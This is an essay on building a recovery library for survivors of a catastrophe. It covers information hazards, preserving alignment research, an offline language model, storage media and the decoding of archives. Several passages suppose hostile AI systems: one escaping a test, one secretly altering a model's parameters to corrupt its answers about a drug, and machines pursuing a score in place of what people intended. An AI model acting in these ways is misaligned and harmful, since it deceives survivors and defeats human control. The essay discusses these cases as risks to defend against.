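It makes sense to leave out methods of mass killing that survivors do not need. The store loses almost nothing, but leaving them out can draw attention to what is missing. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A store should therefore state in one line that it contains no instructions for making weapons, and should not list the missing chapters.

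It makes sense to describe a danger when survivors will encounter it whether or not anyone warns them. A waterworks operator needs chlorine, and must also know that the gas can kill, that it collects in low places, and that people should move uphill and upwind from a leak. Editors can limit the attention hazard by organizing warnings by what a reader might find, such as a leaking cylinder, a sealed laboratory or a field that makes animals sick, rather than ranking them by deadliness, which would help someone who wants to cause harm.

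The remaining rule is to limit access to societies with advanced technology. Some kinds of storage glass need advanced equipment to read, and only a society with rockets could reach copies on the Moon. This assumes that a society able to get the material will also be wise enough to use it, and history gives little reason to believe that. The limit might also fail early, because some laboratories would still be working after a digital shutdown, or if people stopped hostile AI systems late. Whichever group had kept the best equipment could then read the material, while farmers could not.

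| Rule | Material it suits | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | Methods of mass killing | Another source survives, or the gap makes readers curious |
| Describe the danger without the method | Industrial chemicals, contaminated land, sealed laboratories, AI systems that people have confined | The warning points a hostile reader to a weapon |
| Make it readable only with advanced technology | Harmless material that only an advanced society could use | One group keeps its laboratories and gets everything first |

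Most hazardous information should be included with a warning. The list of exclusions should be short, and people from outside the project should help write it, because specialists tend to overrate the importance of their own field. The technological lock is a poor way to guard weapons data, but it works better for delivering specialised knowledge to people once they need it.

### Keeping research on AI alignment

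Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, would be useful only late in a recovery. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, a 2022 forum post by a pseudonymous donor, proposed keeping it for whoever rebuilds advanced technology. The archive would start from a dataset that the research group EleutherAI was compiling, meant to include all alignment research. People around the world would receive small grants to put copies in secure places. A basic kit would hold only work done before the collapse, and an advanced kit would let its keepers continue adding to the archive.

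The post also proposed havens where researchers could continue working. Organisers would buy sites in advance in places that could produce surplus food, and list the researchers to evacuate first.

*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* gives a related reason for the archive, the hope that a recovering society would develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development. A society could hardly do that for AI if it had inherited textbooks on computing but nothing on how AI systems go wrong.

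One commenter objected that new people might not be able to continue the old researchers' work, because researchers develop intuitions over years that a reader may not be able to learn. Collins's study of laser builders suggests the commenter is right. That is a reason to protect researchers as well as papers, but the archive is far cheaper and might be all that survives.

Another commenter worried that the plan might make its supporters look like a cult, and that in films, a privileged group that escapes to an ark while everyone else dies is usually the villain. The donor hoped that most people would see the difference between rich people saving themselves and researchers working for humanity's future. That may be optimistic, since the researchers would be saving themselves too. But the objection applies to the havens and not to a box of printed papers, which doesn't take anyone's place.

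Much of the research describes the AI systems of the 2020s, and a later society might build something different. Some of it is also an information hazard, because techniques that make an AI system follow instructions also make it more useful, and so more tempting to build. The archive could therefore store the technical papers in a form that requires advanced equipment to read. A page in the core books could explain in plain words that a machine trained to score well may learn to pursue the score instead of what people wanted, and warn against letting a machine control anything that people cannot switch off.

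### Would a long delay help?

The donor also argued that a collapse might delay AI development by decades or centuries while basic theoretical work on alignment continued. A commenter explained that building advanced AI takes much more capital than alignment research does, and that a smaller population would have fewer AI projects and less reason to race.

This prediction about what would happen after a collapse has weak points. The donor assumed that the collapse would come before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. If advanced AI caused the collapse, some of the systems and chips might survive, and one group could restart them long before anyone had spare time for theory. The theoretical work would also depend on farmers growing enough to feed the theorists. If nobody did that work during the delay, the delay would only postpone the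 problem.

The same commenter also suggested that a shock such as a nuclear war or severe pandemic might be one of the few remaining ways for humanity to survive AI. Another reader asked why others should not worry that someone who believes this would try to cause such a shock.

The worry is reasonable. Believing that a collapse would usefully delay AI does not justify causing one. A collapse would kill enormous numbers of people and might be permanent, and the delay might achieve nothing. Fear and rivalry among the survivors could also make the next attempt at AI more reckless. People can want a copy of the research to survive a collapse without wanting the collapse to happen.

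Anyone running such an archive should say so in its founding documents and work in the open. The donor expected not to publish updates about the havens, because attention seemed likely to do more harm than good. Secrecy may be sensible for a site that looters could attack, but it would make the blunt question harder to answer.

### An honest account of what went wrong

Survivors will also want to know what happened. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* compares its proposed store to an aeroplane's black box. The store would hold documents and images of the mistakes and events that led to the disaster, including conflicts and the neglect of known risks. Its laser link from Earth would run at a speed that NASA has already demonstrated and carry more than 10<sup>15</sup> bytes a year. That is over 90 times what the proposal allows for each year's new books and journal articles, so the link could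 easily carry a detailed record as well.

The proposal offers no evidence that such a record would make survivors more careful, and the small fires before the disaster in St Louis show that people can ignore a record of warnings. A black box makes flying safer because investigators study it and regulators can order changes. Survivors would at least need a way to study their record, in the form of a short account that teachers and officials could use.

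The comparison is also imperfect because a flight recorder collects data automatically, whereas people would have to choose what goes into a record of a catastrophe, and some of them might share the blame. The lunar proposal acknowledges this problem and recommends involving social scientists. It cites the Golden Records that NASA sent into space on the two Voyager probes in 1977, whose compilers had to decide how to represent humanity. An AI catastrophe would add another risk, because a recorder that collected data from the network until the last moment would also collect whatever a hostile system had written.

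A cheaper version would work on the ground. Each month, the keepers of an attended store could print and date a few pages on AI incidents, official warnings and government decisions, and file them with the earlier ones. If a collapse came, the record would be at most a month out of date. Entries should separate what people knew at the time from what they suspected and include disagreements, because a tidy story written afterwards would hide how the mistakes looked to the people making them. Blank pages at the end would let survivors continue the account.

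The rule about describing dangers without methods applies here too. The record should include the fact that an AI system broke out of a test and what it damaged, but not the technique it used. It should also list the sites where people shut down or confined AI systems, and why, because those entries may be the most urgent in the store.

### Should the store include a language model?

A language model could answer questions that the editors never thought of. Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet* recommends carrying one on a flash drive for emergencies, because questions come up in the field that nobody prepared for. Willison (2025), in *How to run an LLM on your laptop*, describes a half-joking plan to help reboot society with models on a USB stick, which he called "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia".

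AI models are larger than "condensed" suggests. Software can compress each of a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to about half a byte. At that size, a model with 27 billion parameters takes 13.5 gigabytes, more than 20 times as much as the thousand books. Willison also cites a July 2025 comparison by Evan Hahn, in which the model Mistral Small 3.2 took 15 gigabytes and a text file of English Wikipedia took 13.82. The Wikipedia file was probably abridged, since the August 2025 version without pictures took 43 gigabytes. Much smaller models exist, but Willison quotes a report that one with a billion parameters, running on an old phone, made things up constantly.

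Larger offline models have improved quickly. In 2026 Willison found that Qwen 3.8 27B, running on a laptop, could interpret the parameters of another AI model, a skill researchers had just demonstrated in the strongest systems. *Using AI Tools When The Grid or Data Centers Fail*, a personal newsletter from 2026, recommends models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for weak computers, 27 to 35 billion for mid-range ones, and 70 billion or more for the best. Survivors would therefore get better answers if they had saved more powerful computers.

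None of this measures how often an offline model would get a recovery task right. A drill could measure that by giving some teams printed instructions and others a laptop running the model. Small errors add up over a long procedure. If a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get a whole twenty-step procedure right only about two times in three. Editors can test a printed page and correct it for every later reader, but a model may word its answer differently each time, so nobody can check all its answers in advance.

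Tutoring is a stronger reason to include a model than translation. Editors can use today's strongest systems to translate the core books now, and pay nurses and farmers who speak each language to check the result. Tutoring is harder to do in advance. A model can explain a step in another way, mark a learner's work and, with a speech program, teach someone who cannot read. A stored model would help most if a society that depended on AI suddenly lost access to it, because the survivors would have working computers but few experienced teachers.

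Electricity is less of an obstacle than critics suggest. In *Project Nomad*, an online discussion of a kit that combines offline Wikipedia with a language model, an anonymous commenter said that people who needed such a kit would not use precious battery power on a model. If a laptop draws 50 watts and takes two minutes to answer, each answer uses about 1.7 watt-hours, enough to run a five-watt lamp for 20 minutes. At that rate, a salvaged 100-watt solar panel with four good hours of sun could power about 240 answers a day. A bigger problem is that the laptop's battery and drive will wear out and nobody will be making new ones.

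Tampering is a more serious objection. A person can compare two printed dose tables line by line, but nobody can check billions of parameters that way. A checksum would show whether the file had changed since someone recorded the checksum, but not whether the model was sound then. The research that Willison was following found that the strongest systems, GPT-6 Astra in particular, can modify a model's parameters directly. By extrapolation, a hostile system might change a model's answers about one drug and nothing else.

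A model trained on the open web could also give readers information that the editors deliberately left out, and the newsletter praises the models it recommends as "uncensored". Developers can remove hazardous subjects from the training text, but the model could still use hazardous material that a reader supplied.

Survivors of a disaster caused by AI would have good reason to distrust an AI model and might refuse to use it. They might also distrust any books packed beside it. The model should therefore be on a separate computer in its own box, with a plain label, and every other part of the store should work without it.

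Giving the model a narrower job would reduce the risk of error. In 2025, SolarSPELL, an Arizona State University project that supplies offline libraries, described how its partners were further training Meta's open model Llama on its health collection. A nursing student who curates that library supplied questions nurses in the field might ask, along with ideal answers. A recovery store could restrict its model further, so that it only finds and displays pages from the tested collection. A parent could then type "baby hot and won't drink" and reach the page on dehydration without knowing the word. If the model chose the wrong page, the parent would at least be reading something a person had checked.

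Only an attended store has anyone to replace the computer and update the model, so a sealed store should leave both out. After a catastrophe involving hostile AI, even an attended store should keep its computer and model boxed up until people have a clean computer and a copy of the model that they know nobody could have tampered with.

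## Choosing the material that carries the text

A sealed store has no computer, so survivors must be able to read its text with whatever equipment they have. Glass that keeps its marks for ten thousand years would be useless to a farmer who had no way to read them. People need only daylight to read a printed book, but a thousand books fill 25 metres of shelf, and the same text fits on one CD.

### What each material offers

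Paper has the longest record. People can still turn the pages of books printed in the 1450s on paper made from linen rags, though these books make paper look a little more durable than it is, because the ones that rotted are gone. The wood-pulp paper common from about 1850 contained acid that made many books brittle within decades. Makers of acid-free paper usually add chalk to neutralise any acid that forms later, and they expect the paper to last several centuries. Publishers adopted it widely only in the 1980s, so this estimate depends on ageing tests and the comparison with rag paper.

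Microfilm holds photographs of pages, formed from grains of silver and typically shrunk about 24 times. Standards bodies rate silver film on a polyester base to last 500 years in good storage, again based on ageing tests. Film on the older acetate base can shrink and turn acidic within decades. A small roll holds roughly 2,500 pages, so the thousand books would take 120 rolls and about three metres of shelf. Reading it requires a light and a lens that magnifies about 20 times.

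Electronic media hold far more but don't last as long. *Current Data Storage Technologies* (National Academies, 2024) gives hard disks a life of 5 to 10 years. *Time, bits, and nickel* (Momméja, 2024) reports that in 2015 the Internet Archive's staff replaced 2,453 drives that had failed or were about to, nearly seven a day. The National Academies expect magnetic tape to last at least 30 years if its keepers control temperature and humidity. But *Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements* (Tadic, 2026) dates the main tape format, LTO, to about 2000, so no LTO tape has yet reached that age.

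Flash memory, used in memory cards and solid-state drives, stores data as trapped electric charge, which slowly leaks away. The industry standard requires server drives to keep data for only three months without power, and home computer drives for a year. A drive that has rarely been written to may keep its data longer. But the memory comes in one unit with the electronics that read it, and manufacturers design those electronics to last years, not decades. So although a memory card could hold all of Wikipedia, it is one of the worst choices for storage in a sealed box.

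The Norwegian company Piql makes piqlFilm, a photographic film for very long-term storage that can hold both pictures of pages and digital data in patterns of dots. A comment under *Archival Storage* (2025), the text of a talk by the digital-preservation specialist David Rosenthal on DSHR's Blog, reports that the company puts the film's life at 1,000 years at room temperature and 2,000 in cold storage.

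The Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk, a nickel disk just under eight centimetres across, carries 14,000 engraved pages. Momméja quotes an estimated life of 2,000 to 10,000 years. The store's 40 core books come to 12,000 pages, so one disk could hold them all. Each page would occupy about a third of a square millimetre. Under the glass-bead microscope described earlier, which magnifies 170 times, a page would look slightly smaller than a postcard. But light cannot shine through nickel, and the bead sits so close to the specimen that it blocks light from above. Readers would need a better microscope with a lamp beside it.

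| Material | Capacity | Claimed life | Basis of the claim | Needed to read it | Can people buy it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid-free paper | 300 pages a book | Several centuries | Observed for rag paper; accelerated ageing for modern paper | Eyes and daylight | Yes |
| Silver microfilm on polyester | About 2,500 pages a roll | 500 years | Extrapolated from accelerated ageing | Light and a 20-times lens | Yes |
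| Gold-layer recordable CD | 0.7 gigabytes | Over 100 years | Accelerated ageing | CD drive and computer | Yes, from specialist suppliers |
| M-DISC DVD | 4.7 gigabytes | 1,332 years | Extrapolated from the maker's accelerated ageing | DVD drive and computer | Yes, in a shrinking market |
| Magnetic tape | 18 terabytes a cartridge (LTO-9) | At least 30 years | Extrapolated; the format is about 26 years old | Matching tape drive and computer | Yes |
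| Hard disk | Up to 40 terabytes | 5 to 10 years | Observed | Computer | Yes |
| Flash memory | About 1 terabyte in a typical drive | 3 months to 1 year without power | Minimum in an industry standard | Computer | Yes |
| piqlFilm | About 120 gigabytes a reel | 1,000 to 2,000 years | Extrapolated by the maker | Lens for page images; scanner and computer for data | Yes, as a service |
| Etched nickel | 14,000 pages a disk | 2,000 to 10,000 years | Extrapolated | Microscope | By special order |
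| Laser-written glass | 2 to 4.8 terabytes a plate | Over 10,000 years | Extrapolated from tests at 440 to 500°C | Automated microscope, computer, decoding software | No |

### Ageing a disc in an oven

Tadic notes that developers of new media all promise hundreds or thousands of years. Since nobody can wait that long, researchers heat samples to make them age faster and then calculate how long the same damage would take at room temperature. They usually rely on an equation that the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed in 1889. If T₁ is the storage temperature and T₂ the temperature in the oven, the sample ages faster in the oven by a factor of

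e^[(E ÷ k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)].

Both temperatures are in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.15. The constant k is 0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin. E is the activation energy, the energy molecules need to react. An electronvolt is a tiny unit of energy used for reactions between single molecules.

Suppose a disc fails after 1,000 hours at 80°C, and its owner wants to keep it at 20°C. The Arrhenius equation gives an estimate of how long it would last. With the temperatures in kelvin, the difference between 1/293.15 and 1/353.15 is 0.00058, and dividing by Boltzmann's constant in electronvolts per kelvin gives 6.73. If the activation energy is 1.0 electronvolt, the disc would last e^6.73, or about 834, times as long at 20°C, which is 95 years. If the activation energy is 0.8 electronvolts, it would last only about 217 times as long, which is 25 years.

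Researchers estimate the activation energy by testing the material at several temperatures and measuring how quickly its life shortens as the temperature rises. A modest error in that estimate greatly changes the predicted life. Here, lowering the energy by a fifth cuts the prediction by almost three-quarters.

The equation also assumes that the same reaction causes the damage at both temperatures, and it accounts only for heat. The international test standard for recordable discs, ISO (2008), adds humidity through a related formula called the Eyring model. The standard does not cover light, corrosive gases or handling, and it states that discs exposed to them will probably have shorter lives.

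### A disc said to last 1,332 years

In 2013 Millenniata announced that its M-DISC, a DVD with an inorganic recording layer instead of the usual dye, had a median expected life of 1,332 years. *Millenniata Announces Results of ISO/IEC 10995 Standard Tests* (StorageNewsletter, 2013) does not give the storage temperature or the activation energy, so readers cannot check the figure from it alone.

*Durability of recordable DVD±R and DVD made of glass (Syylex)* (Perdereau, 2012) reports an independent test at France's national metrology laboratory. The laboratory kept seven kinds of disc at 90°C and 85 per cent humidity and measured their errors every 250 hours. The M-DISCs failed within the first 250 hours, with an average error score of 870 when the permitted maximum was 280. After 500 hours they were unreadable.

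If the activation energy is 1.0 electronvolt, 250 hours at 90°C is equivalent to about 30 years at 25°C, before accounting for humidity. Millenniata's *Summary Report of ISO/IEC 10995 Test Program* (2013) covers two rival brands of archival DVD, one of which lasted roughly three times as long for every 20-point drop in humidity. At that rate, a drop from 85 to 50 per cent would raise the 30 years to about 200. Reaching 1,332 years would require an activation energy of about 1.3 electronvolts with this humidity correction, or 1.5 without it. The lifetimes Millenniata calculated for its rivals at different temperatures imply activation energies of only about 0.3 and 0.7 electronvolts, although those discs use different materials.

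This casts doubt on the claim but doesn't refute it, because the conditions in the French test may have been too harsh. One Verbatim DVD had lasted 1,500 hours in an earlier test at 80°C but failed within 250 hours at 90°C. With an activation energy of 1.0 eV, the extra ten degrees should have cut its life only to about 600 hours. Another kind of damage, perhaps in the plastic or the glue, may have begun near 90°C. If so, it would not occur at normal storage temperatures, and the equation would underestimate the disc's life.

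In a US Navy test, M-DISCs suffered no data degradation under cycles of heat, humidity and light, while all five dye-based brands showed large increases in errors, according to the Navy report quoted by StorageNewsletter. Light fades dyes, and the French test did not include light, which may explain part of the difference between the two tests' results. In the French test, a DVD with its data engraved in glass did clearly best. All six samples were still readable after 1,000 hours, with hardly any more errors than at the start.

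Tests of ordinary discs give equally conflicting results. Millenniata calculated that the two rival archival DVDs, marketed as lasting 100 and 30 years, would last about three years at 25°C and 50 per cent humidity. For the same conditions, a joint study by the Library of Congress and the US standards agency NIST predicted that every recordable CD it tested, and most of the DVDs, would last more than 30 years. Rosenthal, who kept cheap discs without special care, reported in 2025 that he could still read CDs more than 20 years old and DVDs nearly 18 years old.

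Predicted lifetimes can also be too long. Iraci's *Longevity of Optical Disc Media* compared accelerated aging tests with discs that had aged naturally for up to 17 years. The Arrhenius method gave a realistic lifetime for a recordable CD, but its prediction for a recordable DVD was far too long. The Eyring model did no better with the DVD.

There is reason to prefer a type of CD that has done well in several tests to a DVD with a longer lifespan claimed on its box. The Canadian Conservation Institute's *Longevity of Recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-rays* gives its best rating to a CD with a light-green dye called phthalocyanine and a reflective layer of gold, which does not corrode. It estimates that this disc lasts more than 100 years on average, against 5 to 10 for most recordable Blu-ray discs. It advises recording at moderate speed, storing discs somewhere cool and dry, and testing a sample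 every 5 to 10 years. The thousand books, with their drawings, would need about eight gold CDs.

### Glass, ceramic and DNA

Microsoft's Project Silica, which stores data in glass, has the strongest evidence for a very long life. Its researchers published their results in *Nature* in February 2026, and Rosenthal reviews the figures in *Microsoft's Project Silica* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). A laser fires pulses lasting a few hundred quadrillionths of a second or less into the glass, and each pulse leaves a microscopic mark called a voxel. The laser can vary the mark, so one voxel can hold more than one bit. To read the data, a microscope photographs each layer of voxels and machine-learning software decodes the marks.

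The team stored 4.8 terabytes in 301 layers in a plate of very pure silica glass, 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. A plate of borosilicate, the glass used for oven dishes, holds 2 terabytes in 258 layers, but the equipment is simpler. According to Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology*, the device that reads the plate needs one camera instead of three or four. One laser beam writes 25.6 million bits a second into the silica glass, so it would take about 17 days to fill a plate, but only three minutes to write the text of the thousand books.

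To estimate how long the marks would last, the researchers heated borosilicate samples to between 440 and 500°C and used scattered light to measure how much the marks faded. Using the Arrhenius equation, they calculated that the marks would last more than 10,000 years at 290°C, and longer at room temperature. Rosenthal notes that this is a very large extrapolation, but it has a generous margin, unlike the estimate for the M-DISC. Even if the activation energy were only 0.5 electronvolts, the marks would fade about 13,000 times more slowly at 20°C than at 290°C. Heat is therefore unlikely to erase a plate in ordinary storage. Breakage and chemical corrosion, which the tests did not cover, are more likely to destroy it.

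Nobody can buy a plate yet, however. Black (2026) says in *Project Silica* that the research project finished in 2025 and that the path to a commercial product is "gated only by the laser". Rosenthal, who put the starting price of such lasers at about $50,000, predicts that Silica will fail commercially because archives buy too little storage to bring that price down.

Ceramic data storage is at an earlier stage. Cerabyte, a company founded by Martin Kunze of Memory of Mankind, writes data into a ceramic coating on glass. The Active Archive Alliance's *Long-Duration Storage Needs an Active Archive* reports that the company's own tests at very high and very low temperatures indicate a life of more than a thousand years. Sandle (2026), in *From nanoscale novelty to enterprise data strategy*, writes that the benefits still depend on whether the technology can be scaled up. But people can already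 make and read pages printed on ceramic at normal size, like those in Kunze's salt mine.

Synthetic DNA stores data far more densely than any current medium and can stay intact for thousands of years, but writing it is slow. Rosenthal describes a 2019 machine that cost about $10,000 and took 21 hours to write and read back five bytes. Artdaily (2026) reports that the Library of Congress is putting a DNA storage device in a time capsule. Survivors could read such a device only after rebuilding much of modern biology.

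### The case for copying instead

Rosenthal considers near-permanent media a "seductive but impractical idea" for archives. His argument in *Archival Storage* is mainly economic. Disks and tapes have become steadily denser, so it pays to move data to new ones long before the old ones wear out. Companies replace hard disks after about five years, although the data on the platters would last about 25. Seagate built drives designed to last 25 years, but found that nobody would pay extra for them.

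The medium is also a small part of the cost of storage. A robotic tape library from IBM costs about $20,000, and the 40 cartridges that fill it cost about $4,000. Free cartridges that lasted for ever would save only a sixth of the purchase price, and none of the cost of staff, power or space. Similarly, the storage company Backblaze spent $4 million on 30,000 drives, and halving their failure rate would save it only about $5,000 in labour.

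Durable media protect only against decay. Fire, flooding or sabotage by an insider can still destroy a plate that never fades, so an archive needs several copies anyway. Rosenthal would therefore spend a limited budget on many cheap, unreliable copies that people check and replace.

Lauhoff and Shahidi, who work for IBM's tape business, also see no viable alternative to tape, hard disks and flash within ten years (*Data Storage Trends*, 2026). They put the 2025 price of a terabyte at about $66 on flash, $15 on hard disk and $2 on tape, though the tape figure assumes compressed data and excludes the drive. Their employer has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Rosenthal, who doesn't work there, calls their overview invaluable in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). Seagate's newest kind of hard disk took more than 25 years to go from research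 to large-scale sale, which also supports their forecast.

Large archives already keep moving their data to new storage. Watts and Barr (2026) describe the Library of Congress's "continuous migration", which will next move data out of two robotic tape libraries and off an older tape format. Tadic adds that digital preservation can't be "store and ignore", because a disc might survive for 500 years, by which time no program could open its files. Archivists have to find ageing files, convert them and keep track of the versions.

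This argument is convincing for an attended store. Storing the 600 megabytes of text on any of IBM's three media would cost less than five cents. A caretaker could copy it to a new disk in minutes, so the main expense would be making sure that there is still a caretaker.

### When nobody is there to copy it

Rosenthal and the IBM staff both assume there will be electricity, paid workers and a factory to order from. Rosenthal says that designing a digital archive to last even a century is very ambitious, and that a 10,000-year archive is far beyond what he has in mind. In an unattended store, the cheap copies would fail one after another and nobody would replace them.

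Hard disks and flash memory are therefore the first to rule out. A tape might last 30 years in a controlled climate, but a sealed store has no air conditioning, and survivors would also need a working drive of the right generation. Optical discs would do better because manufacturers have made enormous numbers of CD drives, although they are now phasing them out. A gold CD is worth adding to a sealed box because it takes up little room, but the store should not depend on it.

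The most important property of the material is how little equipment a reader needs. Storage density matters a great deal to a commercial archive but hardly at all for a store this small. Paper requires the least equipment, followed by microfilm, nickel and laser-written glass, which is almost the reverse of their order by claimed lifespan.

Reading equipment can also be introduced in steps, like the instructions. The starter book could explain how to make or salvage a lens for reading the microfilm. A clear glass marble 16 millimetres across magnifies about 20 times, enough to read a page shrunk 24 times, though only a few words at a time. Film, unlike nickel, lets light through, so a reader can hold it up to a window. The keepers should still pack a few good lenses.

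Paper and film both burn, and both grow mould in damp air. The most important pages, such as those on clean water and handwashing, should therefore also be on fired ceramic or stamped steel, in letters large enough to read by eye. A hundred such pages would be heavy but manageable. The nickel disk is for later generations who have microscopes. A few lines of ordinary-sized engraving would make it more useful by showing that it holds text.

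### A combination for each case

These combinations extrapolate from the evidence above, and nobody has tested them on survivors.

After a pandemic or war made worse by AI, the store might have to last several generations without maintenance. The starter and core books should be on acid-free paper, with their first pages copied onto ceramic or steel. The full thousand books should be on silver microfilm, packed with lenses for reading it. One nickel disk could hold a spare copy of the core books.

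If an attack or a shutdown made digital systems unavailable, engineers and nurses would need answers within days, so both the plant binders and the core should be on paper. The rest could be on microfilm, which people can read even where the authorities have banned computers. A set of gold CDs would save time if officials allowed the use of isolated computers.

A society that had stopped hostile AI systems late would mainly need a medium that nobody can secretly rewrite. Printed reference tables come first. The full store should be on write-once discs and microfilm made before the catastrophe and never connected to anything. Rosenthal uses write-once DVDs for his own backups because an attacker could destroy the data but not modify them. Laser-written glass would be ideal if it ever came on sale, because the machine that reads it cannot write, so malware could not alter a finished plate.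 Ordinary hard disks should hold only working copies that people have compared with the fixed ones.

If a society that relied on AI suddenly lost it, most computers would still run. Hard disks are the best choice for this case because they have room for films of skilled work and a whole encyclopedia as well as the books. Caretakers would copy the collection to new disks about every five years. Operators should still keep the plant binders and the starter book on paper, in case the power fails before they have learned to run the plant.

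## Making the store readable without today's computers or languages

A film or a nickel disk may outlast everyone who knew how to read it. *Can Knowledge be preserved in the long run?* (Panigrahy, 2018) explains that reading digital data takes a program to interpret the bits, a machine to run the program, a manual for the machine, and readers who still know the manual's language and technical terms. The BBC Domesday discs nearly became unreadable for lack of a machine to play them, and people opening a sealed store could lack all four at once.

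Panigrahy concludes that knowledge probably cannot be preserved forever, though the essay is informal and doesn't prove this. A printed page avoids most of the problem because it needs no program or machine, but its reader must still know the language.

### What the archivists' standard requires

The Open Archival Information System, a standard that grew out of space agencies' need to keep old mission data usable, gives archivists a common vocabulary for this problem. The latest version, the third edition of ISO 14721, dates from March 2025 (ISO, *Space Data System Practices*, 2025). The agencies' standards body, the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), prepared the text. A draft of this edition defines representation information as whatever turns stored data into something a reader can understand (CCSDS, 2020).

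Suppose an archive keeps a table of drug doses on a disk. The data are the bits. The representation information would include the rule for turning bits into letters and numbers, the layout of the columns, and a note that doses are in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The archive keeps all this in an information package, a container that also holds supporting records. For the dose table these would be:

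- an identifier, like a book's ISBN;
- the reason someone made the table, and how it relates to other documents;
- its provenance, meaning its source, any changes, and who has held it;
- evidence that nobody has altered it without a record, such as a checksum;
- any limits on who may use it.

A package also needs a label that shows how its parts fit together, and it can include a description that helps people find it.

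Representation information may need explaining too. CCSDS gives the example of an English book whose reader knows no English. The archive has to add an English dictionary and grammar in a form the reader already understands. If the dictionary is a computer file, it also needs an explanation, and so on.

The explanations can stop at what the designated community already knows. The archive chooses this community, which is the group of people it keeps the material for. A hospital archive might choose radiologists, who need no explanation of the word "tumour". The archive may also keep fuller explanations for a wider public. People should be able to understand the material without rare resources, including "named individuals", so an archive shouldn't rely on a retired engineer who remembers what a table's columns mean.

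A recovery store with caretakers could follow this rule fairly easily. The designated community for a waterworks binder is the staff of that waterworks, and caretakers can revise the binder as the staff change. But the standard relies on an organisation's staff to update the explanations as the community's knowledge changes. A sealed store has no staff, and its makers cannot know who will open it. They can be fairly sure only that the finders will be able to see, count, and recognise a picture of a hand or a cup. The chain of explanations therefore has to end in material that requires only abilities like these.

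CCSDS also warns archives not to treat working software as a substitute for readable explanations, because software is harder to preserve. The 2025 edition adds "preservation objectives", which are specific things a reader should be able to do with the material. ISO introduced them so that archives could test more consistently whether people understand what is stored. For a recovery store, one objective might be that four adults with no medical training can find the page on dehydration and mix the rehydration drink correctly.

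### From visible text to compressed data

Each level of the store should explain how to read the next, and include something that lets readers check that they have succeeded.

| Level | What the reader needs | Where the explanation is | How the reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large print | Eyes, daylight, one of the languages used | Pictures and counted dots | The dots match the numbers |
| Tiny print | A lens | Large print | A sentence that appears in both sizes |
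| Coded marks | A lens, addition, patience | Large or tiny print | A short word with its answer |
| Coded marks in bulk | A camera, a computer and a decoding program | Tiny print | The first decoded page matches a printed one |
| Compressed data | A longer program | Uncompressed text | A sample in both forms |

For tiny print, the explanation can be a sentence that repeats in smaller and smaller letters until the reader needs a lens. The Rosetta Disk does this on one side, where text in eight languages starts at a size people can read unaided and shrinks as it spirals inwards, so a finder can see that there is more to read. In *Virtual Machines and One Page Computing*, a discussion among old-computer enthusiasts, one contributor suggests putting dozens of pages of instructions in such a spiral. The reader could start with no equipment and would need better microscopes only towards the end.

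The next step is a code, which could represent each letter as a row of five black or white squares, worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from left to right. The reader adds up the values of the black squares and counts that far through the alphabet. White-black-black-black-black makes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15, which is O. Five squares allow 32 patterns, enough for 26 letters, a space and a few punctuation marks.

Anyone who can add can read this code, but only slowly. At ten seconds a letter, a page of 2,000 characters would take five and a half hours, and a 300-page book about 1,700 hours. For anything longer than a label, readers need a machine. The decoding program must find the corners of the pattern in a photograph, measure the spacing of the squares, judge each one black or white, and look up each group of five. A store can describe these steps in plain words, so that a programmer can implement them in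 whatever language is available.

A label explaining how to decode the data works for film, whose marks are visible under a microscope, but not for CDs. The pits on a CD are about half a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and an elaborate error-correcting code scatters each piece of data around the disc, so in practice the reader would need a CD drive.

Compression adds another step to reading the store. A simple method replaces repeated text with a reference to an earlier passage. In "boil the water, cool the water", the last ten characters could become "go back 16 characters and copy 10". Methods like this typically shrink English text to about a third of its size, but one misread number can garble much of what follows. The text of the thousand books already fits on one CD, so compressing it would save little space and add this risk. Compression makes more sense for films of skilled work,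 which would be far too large without it.

### A computer described on one page

Programs are harder to preserve than text because each one runs only on a particular kind of computer. A few might still be worth including in a recovery store, such as a decoder or a training simulator for a power station. Raymond Lorie of IBM proposed a Universal Virtual Computer, an imaginary machine that future programmers could imitate in software. But its description is several dozen pages long, and writing the imitation would probably take weeks.

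Nguyen and Kay (2015), in *The Cuneiform Tablets of 2015*, proposed a much simpler machine, called Chifir. Alan Kay had led the development of Smalltalk, an influential programming system of the 1970s, and they used an early version of it as their example. The finder would proceed as follows:

1. Read a few sentences of plain English engraved on a disk, then look through a microscope at the ones and zeros.
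2. Build a device to read the ones and zeros, since there are millions of them.
3. Arrange the first few hundred thousand as black and white dots, 512 across and 684 down. They form a picture of a page that describes the computer.
4. Write a program that imitates that computer.
5. Load the remaining ones and zeros into its memory and start it.

Chifir's memory works like a row of about two million numbered boxes, each holding a whole number. A counter keeps track of which box to read next. The machine reads four numbers at a time, an instruction code followed by three box numbers. Code 7 adds the contents of the last two boxes listed and puts the sum in the first. If box 501 holds 2 and box 502 holds 3, the instruction 7, 500, 501, 502 puts 5 in box 500. The counter then moves on by four. There are only 15 codes, including ones for subtracting, comparing, jumping to another instruction, drawing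 the screen and reading a key.

Programmers have found the machine easy to build. In *Bootstrapping instruction set*, Sitaker (2018) reports writing the processor in 32 minutes and adding the screen in 28 more. But Sitaker found faults in the description that would matter more to someone with no working example to copy. It gives no test cases and doesn't specify what happens if a program divides by zero or uses a box number that is too high. Sitaker's first test program, a single instruction, contained a mistake and exposed another in the machine.

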